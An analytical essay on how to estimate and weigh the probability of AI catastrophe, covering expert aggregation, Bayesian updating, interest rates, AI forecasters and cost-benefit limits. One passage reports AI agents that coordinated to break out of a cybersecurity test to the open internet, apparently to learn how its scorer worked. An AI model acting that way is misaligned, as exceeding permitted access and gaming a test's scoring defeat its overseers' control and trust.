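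The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and weights the experts by the product. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight. A would get more than 99% of the weight even without the cutoff, and even if B's ranges were ten times as informative as A's.

The evidence that performance weighting helps is fairly good, although Cooke was testing his own method. In 2017 he and Abigail Colson tested it on 33 professional studies, using some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33, which would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good. But the advantage came from narrower ranges, and the performance-weighted answers were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones.

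The seed questions have to test the same skill as the real question. That is plausible for a volcano, since someone who understands last month's tremors probably knows something about next month's. But it is doubtful for AI, because short-run accuracy in the XPT was not correlated with estimates of long-run risk. Superforecasters and experts would also get nearly the same weights anyway, since they were about equally accurate.

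Unequal weights would not change the average much. A simple average of the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% is 1.7%. Giving the superforecasters twice the weight makes it 1.3%, and giving the experts twice the weight makes it 2.1%. A weighted average always falls within the range of the original estimates, so it can't correct the error if they are all too high or all too low.

### Checking that estimates fit together

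Probabilities have to obey certain rules whatever the future brings, so we can test a set of estimates against each other today. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues shows both the value of this and its limits. Its experts gave at least 18 types of AI risk a 10% chance or more of catastrophe by late 2030. If each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would depend on how the risks are related:

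| Relationship between the 18 risks | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All happen together or not at all | 10% |
| About half of each risk comes from one shared cause | 64% |
| Independent | 85% |

In the middle row, a shared cause has a 5% chance of setting off all 18 risks, and each risk also has a separate chance of about 5.3%. The risks can't all be mutually exclusive, because their probabilities add up to 180%.

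Independence is a poor assumption for AI risks. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how harms such as disinformation and concentrated power could make each other worse until together they amount to a catastrophe. Interactions like these would make catastrophes cluster, so the chance of at least one would be lower than if the risks had the same separate probabilities but were independent. But the interactions also raise the separate probabilities, which experts who rated the risks one at a time may not have allowed for. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that the chances of avoiding several kinds of existential catastrophe can't simply be multiplied together, because the outcomes may not be independent.

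For comparison, experts and superforecasters on a second panel, LEAP, gave a 25% chance of a major harm event by 2031. It is unclear from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary whether this forecast assumes that such an event happens by 2050. The 2035 forecast, in the sentence before, does assume this. If the 2031 forecast does too, the experts' overall chance is 25% of the 62% they gave for 2050, or about 16%, and the superforecasters' is 18%. Otherwise, it is 25% for both groups.

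A major harm event has the same financial threshold as a Delphi catastrophe and a much lower death threshold, so it should be more likely. But the Delphi panel gave its most likely risk alone a 21.5% chance, so the chance of at least one Delphi catastrophe is at least 21.5%, even if all the risks coincide. That minimum is higher than LEAP's 16% for a major harm event and just compatible with 25%.

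The definitions explain some of this conflict, though we can't tell how much:

- The Delphi experts could count harm that does no measurable damage, such as a worldwide loss of privacy. The severity scale published by MIT FutureTech told them to use the highest level that any type of harm reached.
- Some of their risks, such as unemployment, could do harm gradually, whereas LEAP asked about an event.
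- Their scenario ruled out new safeguards.
- According to Saeri and colleagues, "severe" financial losses ended at $10 billion and catastrophic ones began at $100 billion. An expert who imagined a loss of $50 billion had to round it up or down.
- The Delphi figures are means and LEAP's are medians.

Quoting both panels as if they described the same danger would therefore be misleading. But the comparison can't show which panel is closer to the truth.

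LEAP's own catastrophe forecasts do better on a similar test. Its experts gave a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 a 2% chance if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that their forecast was 5% without any assumption about progress. If progress could only be slow or rapid, these three numbers would imply a 38% chance of rapid progress, because 0.38 × 10% + 0.62 × 2% ≈ 5%. The forecasts for 2030 and 2050 imply chances of about 24% and 25%. Allowing for a moderate scenario would lower all three implied chances. These chances are believable, so the forecasts are reasonably consistent, though medians don't have to satisfy the equation exactly even if every individual's forecasts do. But passing this test doesn't show that forecasts are accurate, since someone who believed AI was harmless and answered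 0% to every question would pass it perfectly.

### Updating on warning signs

New evidence should change an estimate by an amount that we can calculate. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Bayes' rule says:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the feared outcome will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the outcome won't. A ratio of 2 raises an estimate of 2% to 3.9% and an estimate of 20% to 33%. Two people who accept the same ratio can therefore end up further apart, by 29 percentage points instead of 18.

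The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most discussed warning sign so far. OpenAI's agents attacked the company during a cybersecurity test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. A Bloomberg article, in a Greek reprint by insider.gr, reports that hundreds of agents coordinated to get access to the open internet. It also says that the "doomers" had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, but that their fears may now have entered public consciousness. METR investigated the incident and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

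How much should this change someone's estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe? The table shows four possible views of the break-in, with invented probabilities:

| View | Chance of such a break-in if catastrophe is coming | Chance if it isn't | Ratio | 2% becomes | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless testing would lead to this sooner or later anyway | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 2.2% | 22% |
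| Agents that are hard to control are a moderately bad sign | 60% | 30% | 2 | 3.9% | 33% |
| AI that was going to be safe would rarely do this | 50% | 10% | 5 | 9.3% | 56% |
| An early scare leads to better safeguards | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 1.5% | 16% |

None of these views is absurd. People disagree about the ratio mainly because they disagree about how often AI would do this in a world where everything turns out fine, and nobody has observed enough such worlds to measure that. The ratio also depends on how the event is described. "AI agents secretly organised an attack on a company" sounds much less likely in a safe world than "agents built for hacking went beyond the limits of a badly isolated hacking test", though both describe what happened in the same week in July.

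People often overlook the argument in the last row. The break-in was followed by pauses in training and calls for slower development. If those responses last, they may lower the risk by more than the break-in should raise our estimate of it.

How surprised someone was also limits how far she can change her estimate. To be consistent, her new estimate can't be higher than the old one divided by the probability she had given to the evidence. Someone who put the risk at 20%, and had been 90% sure that something like the break-in would happen by now, can't raise her estimate above about 22%. Many people who warn about AI had predicted such incidents for years. They can fairly say that the break-in supports their predictions, but their estimates should already have accounted for much of it. People who thought it very unlikely have the most to explain.

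Counting related incidents separately can exaggerate the risk. Other companies soon disclosed incidents like OpenAI's. If four incidents were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio would be 2⁴, or 16, which would raise a 2% estimate to 25%. But the companies train and test their models in similar ways, so the first incident made the others less surprising. We also hear about break-ins but not about the thousands of tests in which nothing happened.

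A ratio is harder to fudge after the event if people wrote it down beforehand. McCaslin and colleagues used their interviews to produce 75 questions whose answers would significantly change participants' estimates of AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 if AI enabled 10% of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and again if it enabled 50%. If a trial later finds that AI has reached either level, anyone can look up the risk the experts estimated for it.

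But a question written in advance can exclude an event it was meant to cover. In the survey that ended on 10 June 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

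Smaller accidents may also be a guide to larger ones. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that observable losses of money or life "might well tell us something about larger risks". But we would have to extrapolate a long way. A global catastrophe requires about 16 million times as many deaths as a major harm event, or slightly more than seven tenfold increases. If events become half as frequent with each tenfold increase, catastrophes would be about 150 times rarer than major harm events. If they become a tenth as frequent, catastrophes would be 16 million times rarer. We might learn from fifty small accidents which pattern holds among them, but an AI takeover could have an entirely different cause.

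### Agreement with other forecasters

The XPT's reciprocal scoring assumes that when two capable groups try to predict each other's answers without communicating, the most obvious answer for both to choose is the truth. Ezra Karger and others had tested this on questions whose answers later became known, and reported in 2021 that people rewarded for predicting each other forecast about as accurately as people rewarded for being right.

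That is encouraging, but the groups shared a lot of relevant evidence on those questions. On extinction, they may settle on a number from an earlier survey because it is the obvious one to agree on. Reciprocal scoring also discourages originality. If a forecaster finds a good reason to think the risk is ten times higher than people believe, but expects the other group to miss it, she will score better by leaving it out. The method can catch careless or eccentric forecasters, but not an error that most good forecasters make.

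### What financial markets imply

Investors have money at stake, so prices might reflect what they believe about AI even if they never answer a survey. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates would be high if people expected AI to transform the world soon, for better or worse.

The reasoning starts with why people save. Someone who expects to be much richer in twenty years has less reason to put money aside now, and so does someone who expects to be dead. If people save less and borrow more, interest rates rise. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is:

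*r* = ρ + θ*g* + δ

Here ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption, θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and no extinction risk, the rate is 3% if growth is 2%, and 11% if growth is 10%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either investors didn't expect transformative AI soon or markets were wrong.

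For extinction alone, interest rates are a weak test unless the risk is high and near. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1.05% a year, so if all investors believed it, rates should be about one percentage point higher. That would be noticeable, though government borrowing and central banks can move rates by as much. A 3% chance by 2100 would add about 0.04 points, too little to distinguish from ordinary movements in the bond market. Low rates in 2023 were therefore some evidence against an imminent disaster, or at least evidence that investors didn't expect one, but they were compatible with both the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates for 2100.

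A rise in interest rates would also be hard to interpret, because investors might be expecting fast growth instead of extinction, or AI companies might be borrowing a lot to build data centres. Markets are usually trusted because people who spot a mistake can profit from it. Someone who correctly predicts extinction can borrow and spend the money beforehand, but can't collect a profit afterwards. A few people doing this would hardly move the price of government debt.

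Insurers have experience with rare disasters. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would require someone to describe a disaster in enough detail to estimate its cost. But insurers would still have to get the probability elsewhere, and no insurer could pay claims after human extinction.

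### Asking AI systems

AI models can now forecast too, and researchers can ask them as many questions as they like. Researchers in two recent projects have asked them about catastrophe. In one, a study by Kauk, 241 language models gave a median answer of 10% to the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment.

Kauk asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88% of answers. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, but their estimates were closer together. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates but raised the upper end of the plausible range that models gave.

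The 241 models learned from much of the same text, so it would be a mistake to treat their answers as separate opinions. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources appear in 18% of the explanations. If the errors of *n* judges have a pairwise correlation of *c*, their average is only as informative as that of about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are equivalent to about two independent judges. Nobody can measure the models' actual correlation, because that would require knowing the right answer.

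We wouldn't expect the pattern with price if every model were repeating the same average. More capable models might understand the danger better, but they might also remember more of what they read about AI risk, much of which was written by worried people.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses only four leading models but has them do research. Each week, every model searches the web, reads sources and gives a probability with its reasons. In September 2026 the median forecasts for a global catastrophe caused by AI were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. LEAP's experts had given 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, a fivefold difference.

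One way to check AIRO's forecasts is to convert them to yearly rates. The models gave a 0.01% chance for the next twelve months and 0.47% by the end of 2030, so after the first year the risk must average about 0.14% a year, fourteen times as much. It doubles to about 0.29% a year over the following two decades, then falls back to 0.14% in the second half of the century. The forecasts can all be true together, but anyone deciding whether to believe them should ask why the danger would rise so steeply after the first year.

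The argument for trusting such forecasts is that AI has become good at forecasting. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. One, from the company Cassi AI, had ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

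Superforecasters had good reasons to object. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, points out in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. It also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, because one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. An analysis by Dominus (2026), *The copier line*, supports this suspicion but also makes the human record look less impressive, because none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, including the superforecasters' median, had convincingly beaten the market price they were given.

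An AI model can sensibly forecast an interest-rate decision by copying the market, but no market is worth copying for extinction. The model has to rely on other sources, which in practice are the surveys and essays we are trying to check. If it searches the web, it could also find its own earlier forecasts. If AI has matched superforecasters, it has done so on questions that resolve soon, so its forecasts for 2100 deserve the same doubts as theirs.

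Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, report that a panel of language models can reproduce a structured expert exercise in minutes instead of months. In one comparison, the models' answers were closer to a human panel's than two human panels' answers were to each other. Such panels are useful for testing whether different wording changes the results, or for spotting contradictions before asking real experts. But a panel that resembles human experts can still be wrong, particularly on a subject where the experts themselves may be wrong.

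### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on any of these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count similar past cases, but no past cases are similar enough to extinction from AI. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgment, which they consider too weak a reason for a government to restrict what people do.

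They add that forecasters can't prove their skill with such small probabilities, because ordinary scoring hardly penalizes exaggerating them. If an event has a true probability of 1% and a forecaster always says 3%, her expected Brier score is only (0.03 − 0.01)², or 0.0004, worse than if she had said 1%, so she could overstate the probability of every rare disaster threefold and still have an excellent record.

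Harford has similar doubts, and quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" while saying that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford also doubts that an accurate number would help much. He retells the story of planners at a mainframe company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't seriously consider whether people would get it from mainframes or laptops. Similarly, a government that knew the correct probability of catastrophe still wouldn't know which catastrophe to prepare for.

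One reply is that a minister who refuses to estimate the risk still acts as if it were small by doing nothing, or large by banning new models. Stating a number at least lets other people argue with it. In an essay a few months earlier, Scott Alexander defended such probabilities as a clearer way to express a belief than a phrase such as "fairly unlikely". That seems right, given how differently Sherman Kent's colleagues understood a single phrase.

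This reply doesn't make the numbers more accurate, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that false precision is worse than an honest description in words. They are right that no policy should depend on whether the risk is 3% or 5%, since none of the methods above can distinguish the two, but they go too far if they mean that the numbers are useless. Anyone who gives the people surveyed some credit can still conclude from estimates of 0.4% to 20% that extinction shouldn't be treated as certain or impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, and finding those policies requires someone to state how wide the range is.

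## How much concern does a given probability justify?

A 1% risk can deserve a great deal of concern or almost none, depending on what would be lost and whether anyone can do anything about it. Most people wouldn't carry an umbrella for a 1% chance of rain, but almost nobody would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. If a nearby star had a 1% chance of exploding next year and killing everyone, the danger would be enormous, but spending money on prevention would be pointless because nobody could stop the explosion.

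### Putting a price on a smaller risk

Economists judge a precaution by comparing its cost with the harm it can be expected to prevent. It is worth its cost if:

probability of the loss × size of the loss × share of the risk removed > cost

For deadly risks, the hardest part is putting a value on the loss. US government agencies generally use about $10 million for a "statistical life", which reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of any particular person's life. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they pay $10 million and on average prevent one death.

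Suppose AI gives each person a 0.1% risk of death every year. Removing the whole risk would be worth 0.001 × $10 million, or $10,000 per person per year. A measure that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion a year for the whole US population. A measure that removed a thousandth would be worth $10 per person, although the danger is the same.

The rule gives something like a minimum level of concern for very large losses. Homeowners pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, because losing a house hurts far more than paying the premiums.

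### Jones's estimate for AI

The economist Charles Jones has used this kind of reasoning to estimate what the United States should spend on making AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from these assumptions:

- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, ten years from now.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
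- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year.
- People care only about their own survival, not about future generations.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which is almost as much as the country spends on healthcare. This would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The amount is so large because avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

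Jones then changed one assumption at a time:

| Changed assumption | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 |
| People also value future generations, up to the size of today's population | 29.5 |

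He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about two-thirds of the simulations it was at least 1%, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion a year. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

With Jones's other starting assumptions, the best amount to spend falls to zero once the risk is below about 0.24%. Superforecasters in the XPT put the risk of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%, which on these assumptions would justify no spending, while the AI experts' estimate of 1.1% would justify spending about 17% of GDP a year.

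But the zero depends on a pessimistic assumption about how much risk the first dollars spent would remove. In Jones's starting case, spending 1% of a year's GDP removes only about a third of 1% of the risk. Some cheap measures, such as testing models before release, might remove much more per dollar. If we spread the superforecasters' 0.03% evenly over the years to 2050, removing it would be worth about $107 per American, or $36 billion in total, each year. A programme that removed 1% of it would be worth about $360 million a year. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate can therefore reject Jones's huge budgets and still support a modest one.

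Nobody has measured how well safety spending works, so the 8.1% partly reflects the ranges Jones chose. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. As a rough check, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mortality rate was about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

### Limits for other hazards

Safety regulators often set limits on risk as well as comparing costs and benefits. The UK's Health and Safety Executive sorts risks into three groups. It considers some unacceptable whatever their benefits, and others small enough to be "broadly acceptable". Those in between are tolerable only if reducing them further isn't reasonably practicable. Britain's spaceflight regulator applies the same test, according to the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing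 ALARP*.

The next table combines figures from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* with forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, spread evenly over the years:

| Risk | Chance of death per year |
|---|---|
| Extinction from AI, US public (15% by 2100) | 1 in 480 |
| HSE's limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Extinction from AI, XPT's AI experts (3%) | 1 in 2,600 |
| HSE's limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
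| British farming, forestry and fishing on land, 1999/2000 | 1 in 13,000 |
| Extinction from AI, XPT's superforecasters (0.38%) | 1 in 21,000 |
| HSE's "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Gas accidents in Britain, late 1990s | 1 in 1,510,000 |

The experts' estimate is about four times HSE's limit for the public. The superforecasters' estimate is below that limit but almost 50 times the level that HSE considers broadly acceptable, so a regulator who believed it would still require every reasonably practicable precaution. Spreading the risk evenly across the years probably overstates it for the next few years and understates it for later ones, since both groups expected most of the danger to come after 2050.

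HSE developed its upper limits on risk for nuclear power stations and describes them as guidelines to interpret with common sense. The limits rarely determine decisions, because risks in most industries are well below them and public concern often matters more. For instance, the risk from gas accidents is below the level HSE considers broadly acceptable, but it still takes firm action against landlords who skip safety checks.

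These limits may be too lenient for extinction, because they apply to the risk to one person. HSE is stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. It considers the risk from a single industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

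### Would aviation or nuclear power tolerate a 10% risk?

Experts in the Delphi study gave many types of AI risk a 10% chance of causing catastrophe within five years. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech and worked on the study, says in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that in nuclear power or aviation, "risks at that level would be treated as intolerable".

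He is clearly right if the catastrophe would kill a million people. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, roughly 100 times HSE's limit on the yearly risk of an accident that kills 50 people at one site.

The comparison is less convincing for the study's financial threshold of $100 billion. The nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima each cost more than that, according to government estimates. A 10% chance every five years would produce about one and a half such accidents in 70 years, and nuclear power has had two in about that time. Germany closed its reactors after Fukushima, but most countries with nuclear power kept theirs. So governments have tolerated roughly a 10% risk of a $100 billion loss every five years from the whole industry, even though they wouldn't accept it from one plant. Aviation is similar, since airliner crashes that kill at least 50 people happen in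 most years and people still fly.

A government also can't decide what to do about a risk just by calling it intolerable. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask which precautions would work or what they would cost, but their results allow a rough estimate of the benefit. For dangerous capabilities, the experts thought pragmatic precautions would lower the chance of catastrophe from 21.5% to about 12%. If the catastrophe were a $100 billion loss, that reduction would be worth about $9.5 billion. If it were a million deaths, at the usual American valuation of $10 million each, the reduction would be worth about $950 billion. The study treats these outcomes as equally severe, but by this valuation the deaths are 100 times worse.

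### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Multiplying a big enough loss by its probability can justify almost any cost. Suppose humanity could have 10 trillion descendants, and we value each of their lives at $10 million. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save 10,000 lives on average, worth $100 billion. Nobody can tell whether a policy lowers the risk by one in a billion or raises it by that much, so anyone with a vivid enough story could use this reasoning to justify spending the whole budget. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

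In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley accept part of this objection. They argue that democratic governments can't base policy on counting all future people, because that would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation. But they also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. With eight billion people alive today, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of everyone dying would save eight lives on average, so about $80 million would be a reasonable price for the world to pay.

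The estimates in this debate, including the superforecasters' 0.38%, are also much larger than one in a billion. People do act on tiny probabilities when they have good evidence for them, as when aviation engineers design against extremely rare failures. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust arguments that depend on probabilities too small to measure, but it doesn't apply to most forecasts of AI risk. Those forecasts may still be unreliable for other reasons.

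### The benefits of going ahead

Precautions can cause deaths as well as cost money. HSE notes that electricity carries a risk of death of about one in a million a year but saves many more lives than it takes, by powering things like lighting and life-support machines. AI might do the same by speeding up medical research, so delaying it could cause deaths.

Suppose AI would reduce deaths worldwide by 1%, or about 600,000 a year. Counting all lives equally, delaying AI by a year would be worth it only if that lowered the risk of extinction by more than 600,000 ÷ 8 billion, or 0.0075 percentage points. The delay would have to remove only 1/400 of the risk for someone who puts it at 3%, and about 1/50 for someone who puts it at 0.38%. But if AI would halve deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk by 0.375 points, which is an eighth of the 3% estimate and nearly all of the 0.38% one.

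The case for delay depends as much on how many lives AI would save as on how dangerous it is. In an earlier paper, Jones modeled a society choosing how much extinction risk to accept in return for faster growth, and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI greatly reduced mortality. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of pausing to work on safety, and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks. That makes sense because a pause postpones most of the benefits instead of giving them up. Some precautions, such as better security against the theft of models, might hardly delay the benefits.

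### Do warnings about extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics think talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and to contain today's actual risks.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people, about 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent.

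Participants who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't become less worried about immediate harms overall. In the first experiment, their rating of AI's ability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, participants did expect immediate harms to have less impact if they occurred, but the drop of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. It didn't reappear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. In every group in that experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

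This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. But the experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of news coverage. People also rated the two kinds of harm separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering the other. Parliaments and funding bodies have limited time and money, so giving more to one harm leaves less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the result leaves open whether warnings about extinction affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

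Critics who say such warnings crowd out attention to present harms would have to show that the warnings diverted attention or money from those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, and offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the boom, which then made people worry about extinction. Reducing extinction risk and reducing present harms don't always compete, either. Saeri and colleagues point out that safeguards built into a model can reduce several risks at once, from disinformation to weapons development.

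### Wrong about the risk and wrong about the response

Someone can overestimate a risk and still support too little action against it. Suppose the true risk of death from AI is 0.1% a year, as in the worked example, so a measure that removes a tenth of it is worth $1,000 per person per year. Here are two people who are wrong about both the risk and the measure:

| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the yearly risk is | 1.5% | 0.01% |
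| At that risk, the measure would be worth | $15,000 | $100 |
| Would actually pay | $50 | $3,000 |

Maria overestimates the risk fifteenfold but would pay only a twentieth of what the measure is worth. She might doubt that it would work, or expect AI companies to do what they want regardless of her actions. Tom would pay three times what the measure is worth even though he underestimates the risk tenfold, perhaps because he dislikes AI companies for other reasons and wants them restrained.

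There may be many people like Maria. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction haven't produced sustained public pressure, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about closer harms, such as lost jobs and damaged relationships. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a stake in which message works, but they did test messages on 1,063 people.

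Correcting someone's estimate can even make their response worse. If Maria learned that the true risk was 0.1% and reduced her offer in proportion, she would pay about $3 for a measure worth $1,000. Tom might offer too much, perhaps $30,000, after learning that the risk was ten times higher than he thought.
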